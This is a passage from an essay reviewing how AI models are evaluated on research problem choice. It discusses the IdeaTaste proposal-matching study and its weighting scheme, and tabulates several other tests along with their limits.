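Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, leave the choice more open. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. They summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A match on a heading counts for more if such matches are rare, with a weight of

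*w* = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that heading. If half of the papers share a problem with another paper, a match on the problem has a weight of 1. If one in eight shares a research plan, a match there has a weight of 3.

Human papers overlap little with one another, scoring between 11% and 14% on this measure, depending on the area. On average, the agents reached only 18% of that human level. They matched the problems and motivations of human papers much more often than the approaches and plans. From this, Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a community is pursuing but struggle to turn them into the approaches it later uses.

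Agreement with a research community is a doubtful standard for problem choice, because communities choose badly too. An agent that proposed another sparse autoencoder design in early 2024 would have matched human research well, while one that proposed ImageNet in 2007 would have matched very little of it. The team partly addressed this objection by asking experts to review proposals without knowing which came from AI. Proposals that resembled no human paper received the worst ratings, which the team takes as a sign that they were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. This is probably true of most of them, but the experts belong to the community whose choices are in question, and they could also have rated a proposal like ImageNet poorly.

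### What the tests leave out

The table sets out what each test asks a model to choose and how it decides whether the choice was right.

| Test | What the model chooses | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues; Mule and colleagues | The better of two methods | Published benchmark results |
| Tong and colleagues | The more important of two papers | Citations so far |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Experiments on a set problem | Score on hidden data |
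| Trehan and Chopra | A project's next step | The authors' recommendation |
| Zhong and colleagues | A proposal within a research area | Resemblance to the next year's papers |

The strongest evidence is about experiments on a set problem, where the best model now seems to work more efficiently than experts on small tasks with quick feedback. The evidence that models can predict which method will win on a benchmark is weaker. When a model has some freedom to choose the question, the test compares its choice with what people chose and doesn't measure what the choice led to. Citation prediction is a partial exception, because a paper's citations depend partly on its question. But they also depend on how useful the paper is as a tool and how famous its authors are, and citations alone don't separate these factors.

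No test has yet measured whether a model can recognize a question worth years of work, or a popular question that isn't. Such a test is hard to build because it may take a decade to learn whether a question was worth pursuing, and nobody sees what would have come of the questions that people didn't pursue. Testing models on past cases is also difficult, because current models were trained on text that describes how ImageNet and AlphaGo turned out.

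A team could start a test now by having AI models rank open research questions and storing the rankings until the results are known. Cortes and Lawrence could compare the 2014 review scores with later citations only because someone had kept the scores. But the AI models would be long out of date by the time anyone could check their rankings.
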